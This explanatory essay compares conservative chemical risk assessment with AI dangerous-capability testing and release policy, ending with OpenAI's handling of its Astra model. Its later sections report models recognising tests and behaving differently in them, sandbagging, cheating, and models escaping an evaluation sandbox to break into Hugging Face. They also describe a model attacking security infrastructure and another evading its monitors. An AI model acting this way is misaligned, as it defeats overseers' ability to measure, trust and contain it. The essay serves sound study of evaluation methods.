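Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, agreed that uneven caution can put risks in the wrong order and discourage research. For instance, if a regulator uses only the animal study that shows the highest risk, a company has little reason to pay for another study. But he thought many critics were too confident that lower estimates would be more accurate.

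In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel points out that the mean can be far above the typical value. His example is radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded it, because a few very high readings raised the average.

The same thing happens in the right-hand column of the table, where the uncertainty is so wide that the mean is about four times the 95th percentile. A regulator who corrected for compounding by using the product's own 95th percentile would therefore choose a figure below the mean, the figure Nichols and Zeckhauser want officials to use. In the left-hand column, the 95th percentile is almost four times the mean, so whether a given percentile is too cautious depends on how wide the uncertainty is. But multiplying three 95th percentiles gives about 30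 times the mean in both columns, so Finkel's argument does not justify that practice.

Another argument for cautious estimates is that they can be more stable than best-fit estimates. Finkel discusses two otherwise identical animal studies whose results differ by a single tumour. The added cancer risk at a low dose, estimated from the best-fitting curve, is about 1 in 1.7 million in one study and 1 in 10,000 in the other. The upper confidence limits, which allow for chance in a small sample, differ by only 25%.

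Finkel also argued that choosing a central estimate involves a value judgement. Choosing the median implies that underestimating a risk is as bad as overestimating it, while choosing the 95th percentile implies that underestimating it is 19 times as bad as overestimating it (95 ÷ 5). He wanted assessors to report the whole distribution of possible risks and let officials choose openly how cautious to be. He acknowledged that this would be expensive and hard to explain, and that interested parties could manipulate it. He largely agrees on this point with Nichols and Zeckhauser, who also want officials to see the uncertainty.

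The EPA has continued to use default assumptions, the standard values and methods it applies when it lacks data on a particular chemical or site. In *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004), EPA staff said they aimed to avoid both underestimating risk and grossly overestimating it. They considered the agency's use of defaults consistent with the US National Research Council's advice in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994).

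### Assumptions that only looked cautious

The argument so far depends on each assumption being cautious. Finkel gives several examples of assumptions that were not, or that nobody knew to be. For instance, the EPA based estimates of cancer risk on the most sensitive animals tested, but it usually had only four groups to choose from (male and female rats and mice). People may be more sensitive than all four, so these estimates may not have been worst cases.

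Scientists also widely believed that a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer was the most cautious plausible assumption. John Bailar and colleagues tested this belief and found that, for a significant number of chemicals, risk rose faster at low doses than a straight line would predict. One was vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic. A line drawn from animals that breathed 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million underestimated its potency by a factor of nine, compared with a line drawn from animals that breathed up to 200 parts per million. Enzymes in the body convert vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, but they cannot keep up at high doses, so extra exposure at those doses does less additional harm.

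Refinement can remove caution without anyone noticing. In 1987 the EPA reduced its estimate of the potency of the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8. It relied on chemical industry researchers' model of how mice and people process the chemical. The model needed 46 biological values, such as rates of blood flow, and the EPA used a single best estimate for each.

Two scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences then ran the model 1,000 times, drawing its 46 values at random from plausible ranges each time. They used the 50th-highest result as an estimate of the 95th percentile, and it was about 1.5 times the EPA's original figure. The new model included more biology than the old method, but the EPA had replaced an upper bound with a best estimate. To remain as cautious as before, the agency might have needed to raise its estimate instead of lowering it.

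Better data can lower one part of an estimate while raising another. At a smelter in Tacoma, Washington, the EPA cut its estimate of the arsenic leaving the main chimneys to about a quarter of the earlier figure. It also found that emissions from leaks and valves were twice what it had estimated. Those emissions were closer to the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections roughly cancelled out.

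### Checking the estimates against observation

The most direct test of an upper bound is to compare it with what happens. Finkel reported that scientists could make this comparison for cancer with only about two dozen substances, such as cigarette smoke and chromium, for which they had reasonably reliable data from both animals and people. One research group found that the potencies estimated from animals by conservative methods agreed fairly well, on average, with those observed in people.

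That result is evidence that the methods don't grossly exaggerate, but it is also evidence against treating their estimates as upper bounds. An upper bound should be higher than the observed value almost every time, and a method that is right on average will probably give estimates that are too low for some substances. The human figures may also have been too low, because they generally came from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

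Checks of exposure models have also found both underestimates and overestimates. Finkel cites studies showing that models of how pollutants spread through air and water often underpredicted real concentrations, especially in complicated terrain. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an error in the other direction. The EPA estimated exposure to benzene from factories using weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions often trap pollution near the ground. Industry critics substituted local weather data for each factory and concluded that the agency's estimates were more than 50% too high on average.

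Levine and colleagues caution that the usefulness of measurements depends on when and how often researchers take them. If rain washes a pesticide into a stream and the peak lasts one day, monthly sampling has about a 1 in 30 chance of catching it. A long series of low readings is therefore weak evidence that a model's worst case is high enough. A single reading above that worst case is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, although the cause may be a farmer who ignored the label rather than an error in the model.

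When regulators define the worst case as a percentile, they have to check how often measurements exceed it. Real concentrations should exceed a 90th-percentile estimate in about 10% of the situations it covers. If they exceed it in 30%, the estimate is too low, even if every assumption behind it seemed cautious.

Researchers can check a low tier's toxicity limits by comparing the concentration it would allow with the lowest concentration that harms a community of animals in an outdoor pond. The tier passes if the allowed concentration is lower for every pesticide they test, but a small sample can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the tier passed for all 20 pesticides tested, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The comparison also depends on pond experiments, which can miss real effects.

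### Harms the model leaves out

Some of the largest errors come from routes of exposure that assessors never included. Finkel points to people who inhale chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water. The amount they inhale may exceed even a generous estimate of what they take in by drinking the same water. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of mercury from a factory chimney. Neighbours may inhale some of it, but the greater danger may come from eating local fish, which accumulate the mercury after it settles on a lake.

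Screening one chemical at a time can also clear a mixture that should be flagged. Four insecticides in one pond might each have a risk quotient of 0.15, below the EPA's acute level of concern of 0.5 for fish. If they harm fish in the same way and their effects add up, the combined quotient is 0.6, which is above that level. Sometimes the combined effect is greater than the sum. Among asbestos workers who had smoked, the cancer rate was more than three times what researchers would have predicted by adding the two separate risks.

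People also differ more in their susceptibility to cancer-causing substances than the standard cancer assessments of the 1980s allowed for. Finkel's preliminary study suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average person. An estimate that treated everyone alike could be far too low for that 5%, even if it was reasonable for the average person.

A screen is protective if the true exposure *T* does not exceed the screening estimate *S*. *T* is the sum of *M*, the true exposure through the routes in the model, and *O*, the exposure through routes the model omits. Cautious assumptions about the modelled routes make *M* less than *S*, but they do not limit *O*. If *S* is ten times *M*, the screen is protective as long as *O* is no more than nine times *M*.

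Finkel used this to defend some apparently excessive assumptions, since an overestimate in one part of an assessment may compensate for an omission elsewhere. If *S* falls from 10 to 2 while *M* is 1 and *O* is 4, the refined figure is a better estimate of the modelled exposure but is below the true total of 5. He therefore wanted anyone proposing a refinement to show that it improved the assessment as a whole. Engineers use safety margins in a similar way, to cover failures they have not identified. But nobody can know whether a margin is large enough without some evidence about what the assessment omits. The same is true of AI tests that leave out some of the ways a model could help an attacker.

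For pesticides, some of that evidence arrives after approval. Moore and colleagues note that the EPA considers reports of harm to wildlife and reviews existing products about every 15 years. But a small increase in cancer is much easier to overlook than a river full of dead fish. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an EPA study from the 1980s that used the standard cautious assumptions and estimated that several dozen airborne pollutants caused fewer than 2,000 of the 850,000 cancers Americans developed each year. Even if the true number had been twice as high, these cases would have made up less than half of 1% of the total, and the extra ones would have been very difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation.

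## What an upper bound can mean for an AI model

A chemical screen can safely clear a product only if its estimate is at least as high as the true exposure. By contrast, OpenAI describes any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use in its 2025 framework. This seems to contradict the view that AI screens overstate danger, which is based on the fact that a model can pass a virology test without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

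Both can be true because they concern different quantities. Let *p* be the share of proxy tasks that evaluators get a model to complete, *P* the share that the most skilled user could get it to complete, and *A* the share of real attacks that would succeed with its help. Evaluators may not have the best tools or methods, so *p* is no greater than *P*. If every successful attack includes the proxy task as one of its steps, *A* is no greater than *P* either. But *p* can be larger or smaller than *A*.

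Suppose evaluators measure *p* at 30%. That result could be 15 times the real success rate, if *P* is 50% and only 2% of attacks would succeed, or half the real rate, if *P* is 90% and 60% of attacks would succeed.

Pesticide assessors have an advantage over AI developers because some of their inputs have a natural maximum. Farmers can't treat more than 100% of a crop, so an assessor who assumes they treat all of it can't underestimate the share treated. The equivalent for an AI test is a perfect score, but a developer who assumed every model could achieve one would flag every model.

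### Capability and risk

Risk depends on exposure as well as capability, so an upper bound on a model's capability is not an upper bound on its risk. Evaluators often assume the worst about who will use a model and what obstacles those users will face. Their risk estimate may therefore combine too low a figure for capability with overly pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and they may not know which error is larger.

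*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. If the unrestricted model has dangerous abilities but its safeguards reliably prevent their use, the developer may be able to offer it as a monitored online service, but should not let people download it. If even the unrestricted model shows no dangerous abilities, weak safeguards matter less for now, although the developer will need better ones for a more capable successor.

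Neither test gives an upper bound, because evaluators may fail to draw out everything the unrestricted version can do, and attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Companies rarely published both results when Bowen and colleagues reviewed their reports. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested a "low-refusal" version but did not specify how often it still refused.

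### The argument from a failed test

Developers commonly infer that a model is safe to release because it failed their dangerous-capability tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine the unstated assumptions behind this inference. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. The argument needs at least four premises:

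- Nobody can cause the harm with the model's help unless the model can do the proxy task.
- The evaluators got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
- Tools that people invent later will not change the result.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.

If all four are true, a model that fails the test can't help anyone cause that harm. Passing the test proves much less, because under the first premise, the proxy task is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. A model that knows a lot about viruses may be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can, a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. A novice who succeeds in a professional laboratory may still fail in a garage.

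A developer facing an expensive delay can raise an objection of this kind after each test the model passes. Harder tests are closer to the real attack and leave fewer objections, but failing one is less reassuring. A model that can't manage an easy early step is probably far from being useful to an attacker, while one that narrowly fails a full rehearsal might succeed with slightly better tools. Developers therefore need easy tests to clear weak models and hard tests to learn whether strong models are dangerous.

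### Other routes to the same harm

Failing a proxy task doesn't show that a model is safe if attackers can reach the same goal without the skill being tested. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can break into a company's server by finding a flaw in the software. A model that fails this test could still help an attacker get in by writing a convincing email to an employee.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this premise for human misuse, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. That is harder when the attacker is a government with its own specialists, and harder still when it is an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no person had considered. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data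 might notice biological threats that human experts miss.

They also warn against being too reassured by tests of separate skills. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack may pick up what it lacks from material in the conversation, such as a manual or a worked example. Test scores are also a poor guide to real-world performance. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but real attackers do not choose their problems from the same set.

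The premise is most plausible when every route to a harm must include the same few well-known steps. Growing a known pathogen is closer to that description than breaking into a computer network, which may have hundreds of possible entry points.

### Testing a model at full strength

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance, and it can greatly change a result. When researchers first ran a set of hacking exercises called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when given several.

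Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a model has a chance *q* of completing a task and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would then have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks essential knowledge will fail every time. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which may be easy with a break-in but slow and expensive with a biological experiment.

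The same arithmetic gives one genuine upper bound. If a model fails all 60 independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. But this bound applies only to that version of the model, with those tools, on that kind of task. It accounts for chance in the sample but not for other sources of error in the test. Even a success rate just below 5% would be enough for an attacker who could make many attempts.

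OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get from a model. Its framework calls for the most capable settings, the best scaffolding available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Otherwise, evaluators may mistake a refusal for inability. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests, so it was hard to tell what they could do. However, tests with lowered safeguards have led to intrusions into real computer systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

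Evaluators have to do more if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that evaluators fine-tune such a model themselves. A worst-case test of this kind would measure the model after further training in the dangerous subject, rather than in the form the developer plans to publish. The developer could also compare the result with the best models already available for download. This would indicate how much the release would add to what attackers already have, which is a more modest claim than a limit on the harm they could do.

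Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. They allow an exception in principle for human misuse, where evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do. Access to unrestricted versions and to fine-tuning gives evaluators an advantage over attackers, as long as attackers cannot steal the model. This advantage largely disappears once the weights are public.

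An upper bound of this kind depends on who the attacker is. Careful testing can support the claim that an amateur with a few thousand dollars could not get the model to exceed the bound. The same claim about a government's hacking unit would need much stronger evidence, and evaluators may not know what such a unit can do.

### Leaving a margin for later tools

OpenAI treats the results of one-time tests as lower bounds on a model's capability, because later tools can raise its score, and commits to reassessing its tests as techniques change. Reassessment helps most when the model is an online service, because the developer can still tighten access or withdraw the model, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

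The usual remedy is to leave a safety margin by acting while an AI system's score is still some way below the worrying level. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a simple model that helps show how large the margin might need to be. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. The system's true level is *y*ₜ, and the estimate *ŷ* is the highest level at which any test detects an ability. They assume that the system fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

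How far the estimate falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*(*u*), at each level *u*. The probability that the estimate is no higher than *y* is

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y* to *y*ₜ. If sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has reached a threshold *y*\* is 1 − e^(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). For a system well above the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall is about 1/*k* points. The table gives the chance of detection on an invented ten-point scale with the threshold at 6.

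| True level of the system | Sensitive tests (*k* = 1) | Weaker tests (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 63% | 39% |
| 8 | 86% | 63% |
| 9 | 95% | 78% |

A system exactly at the threshold escapes detection because the estimate is always too low. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the developer must act once the estimate is within 3/*k* points of the threshold. With the sensitive tests, that means acting on any estimate of 3 or higher. But a system truly at level 5, which is below the threshold, would then have an 86% chance of triggering a false alarm. With the weaker tests, the margin would have to be six points, so the developer would act on any estimate of 0 or higher and flag every system.

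The formula also shows why developers need tests harder than the ones their models currently pass. If no test goes beyond level 6, the estimate can't exceed 6, however capable the model becomes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for more severe dangers and tests near the current estimate. They warn that competition between developers may leave too little money for good tests, or discourage developers from acting on the results.

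Nobody knows *k*, and evaluators would struggle to estimate it in such a new field. Dangerous abilities also may not fit on one scale. The assumption that the estimate is never too high can fail too, because a model may find a shortcut that earns credit without showing the ability being tested. In its writing about evaluations by outside organisations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for such shortcuts and for refusals that obscure what a model can do.

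Developers also use margins to cover the training of future models. They look for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework both explicitly discussed such a buffer. They consider the idea poorly supported, because the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities may be smaller than developers expect, and the two may appear at once if the same improvement produces both.

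### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pesticide, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a capability test. A model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, so recognising a test is not by itself evidence of sandbagging.

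AI models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of their US counterparts within months. OpenAI acknowledged in December that its models get better at spotting tests with each generation, according to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026). Stronger models notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so they may easily recognize as artificial a test environment that seemed real to the previous generation.

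The effect on behaviour is less predictable. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings during long tasks in tests and in comparable real work. The models behaved worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, and mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

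The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because many took the warning for a trick. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen also found that simply telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, whereas telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests were matched to real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

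A newer model may respond differently to the same change in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a test that tempted it to cheat. With an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

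These experiments measured how models behave, not whether they hide dangerous abilities. Alignment tests also measure behaviour, by checking whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some of these tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and likewise thought that test recognition might have weakened the alignment results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

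Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models might reduce their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on people's instructions or by their own choice, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring. Anthropic also thought its models might recognise tests more often than its researchers could detect. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

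These findings make it harder to defend the assumption that a model did not underperform on purpose, but they do not show that any released model has hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic presented sandbagging mainly as a possibility, and in OpenAI's experiment the models looked less safe in tests than in use. A developer can't correct for a model's ability to recognize tests by adding a fixed amount to every score, because the error can go in either direction.

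Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. The model can still recognise these simulations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. The method is also better for finding everyday misbehaviour than for measuring rare skills, since few ordinary conversations involve making a weapon. Anthropic builds some tests from its own internal records, and also monitors models after release so that its case for safety does not depend entirely on realistic tests.

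### OpenAI's "conservative upper bound"

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using a "conservative upper bound" on how the model would have scored without it. Fine-tuning is one candidate elicitation method. Barnett and Thiergart think it might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It would not work for abilities that no human has, because nobody could provide the training examples.

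OpenAI's table of responses gives no formula for the upper bound, but a simple example shows how one might be calculated. Suppose a model completes a task in 10 of 100 attempts, and in 30 of the failures its written reasoning contains signs of deliberate underperformance. If evaluators discard those 30 attempts, the success rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. If they assume the model would have succeeded in all 30, the rate is 40%. The second figure is more cautious, but it is an upper bound only if the other 60 failures were genuine.

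The upper bound depends heavily on what evaluators count as a sign of sandbagging. If they treated every mention of being tested as possible sandbagging, a model that mentioned it in 57% of attempts, the lowest rate in Hsu and Arnesen's tests, would have an upper bound of at least 57% even if it never completed the task. Evaluators would then flag almost any model. If they counted only open admissions of underperformance, they would miss a model that underperformed on purpose without saying so in its written reasoning.

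According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so its approach may change. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require every developer to publish the assumptions behind its tests and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they would halt development of high-risk systems, even if the tests had found no dangerous capabilities. They also believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, so their rule would halt development of those systems whatever the tests found.

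## How AI developers turn screening results into release decisions

No test can firmly establish the limit of what an AI model can do, so developers have to make release decisions on incomplete evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what companies' policies for these decisions have in common, including plans to test models without underestimating their capabilities, timetables for testing, and conditions for halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. One important difference between the policies is what a developer must do when a test suggests that a model may have a dangerous capability but neither confirms it nor rules it out.

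### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only employees will use them. An existing model may need another review if OpenAI changes how it offers the model, for example by publishing its weights.

Before release, staff run "scalable evaluations" on each of these models. These automated tests use proxy tasks and are suited to frequent releases. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability.

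OpenAI wants these first-tier tests to have both high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that really have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that the tests flag. If 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and the tests flag 18, including 9 of the dangerous ones, recall is 90% but precision is only 50%, because half the flags are false alarms. Poor precision is acceptable in a pesticide screen, by contrast, because later tiers will catch the false alarms. OpenAI would struggle to measure either precision or recall, since there are few frontier models and nobody knows their true capabilities for certain.

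Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which can respond in three ways:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one, and recommend no further action. The framework allows this if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
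- It can ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence.

A deep dive is OpenAI's version of a refined assessment. Experts may try to get the model to behave dangerously, or an outside organisation may run a costly study, such as a biology lab trial. OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to review its methods. Like European pesticide regulators, the company uses its expensive studies partly to check that the cheap tests work.

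The group bases its finding on all the available evidence, including how well the tests were designed, and not on a score alone. OpenAI has not specified in the framework what a deep dive must show before the group can clear a model that exceeded an indicative threshold.

If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more safeguard tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions for release. OpenAI used to check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. It now considers that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

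The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Company leaders appoint the group's members. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, supports the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not define "sufficiently" numerically. Two careful reviewers could therefore both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions from the same Safeguards Report.

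### Treating a model as High without proof

None of the group's three options quite fits a model that may or may not have crossed the threshold when the company wants to release it. OpenAI has treated such models as though they had crossed it, a practice called precautionary classification. It did this for biological capabilities in 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's system card (its safety report), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then.

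At the High level, this kind of caution has fairly minor drawbacks. The developer can still release the model once it has added safeguards, and a false alarm mainly means that some legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions. A false alarm at the Critical level could be much more disruptive, because the framework places conditions on development as well as release. A company that cannot rule out Critical capability therefore has a strong incentive to keep testing.

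### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical on 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, and announced this the next day. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company then restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So not every pause that summer was a response to Astra's test results.

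| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It had preliminary evidence of Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It announced no new finding | Restarted the large training run |
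| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra was Critical | Released Astra with limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities |

In the weeks between the warning and the confirmation, OpenAI gathered several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, a problem evaluators call contamination, so the model could have been recalling answers instead of working them out.

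To avoid contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently publicized serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Contamination would have made Astra look more dangerous than it was, so the new test checked for a false alarm. The test plays the same role as measured rainfall in a pesticide assessment, and here the better data supported the original concern.

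The benchmarks mostly involved known flaws, whereas Critical capability involves finding new ones. Expert-led assessments came closer to testing this. In them, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from its whole investigation that Astra was Critical.

This is strong evidence about a browser and an operating system, but OpenAI's definition of Critical is broader, so the company had to generalise from a few results. That may well be reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in common use, but outsiders can't check the reasoning from the results in the announcement. OpenAI also hadn't specified in its August announcements what result would have cleared Astra.

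The announcements also do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so the public cannot tell from them whether the group formally requested a deep dive on 7 August, or how closely the leaders' final decision matched its recommendation.

### How OpenAI decided to release a Critical model

A model can still be released after a Critical finding. OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive users.

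In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 such requests against Astra would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect misuse, sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, and investigates suspicious activity.

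To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI recreated the kind of situation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

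But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When evaluators pushed Astra to evade monitors, mainly by instructing it to, it could underperform on purpose without detection. This is not evidence that Astra did so of its own accord, but it weakens any upper bound that relies on signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. A low score from a similar model would therefore be less reassuring.

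### Whether OpenAI followed its own policy

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but did not stop all of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

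Whether this broke the policy depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began only when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, since its 1 September announcement describes what they must achieve. If the duty began when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, the company should have stopped all development of Astra in early August until it had specified the safeguards. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, but it does not make clear whether an unresolved flag is enough to require a halt.

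Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the safeguards met the right standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for High capability, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August the company promised to revise it because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

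OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by late November. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it said it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Its *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among announcements from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but only to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). The company therefore seems to have classified and released its first Critical model under a policy it had expected to replace beforehand.

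### Anthropic's two assessments and Google DeepMind's alerts

The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing more explicitly into a preliminary screen and a comprehensive assessment. The screen determined whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had assessed comprehensively. One sign was an improvement on automated tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. Anthropic also required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

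The preliminary assessment took little work because it measured how much a model had changed, not how dangerous it was. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger another comprehensive assessment. If each new model had 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, the second would have 2.9 times as much as the last comprehensively tested model, and the third would have 4.9 times as much, enough to require a comprehensive assessment.

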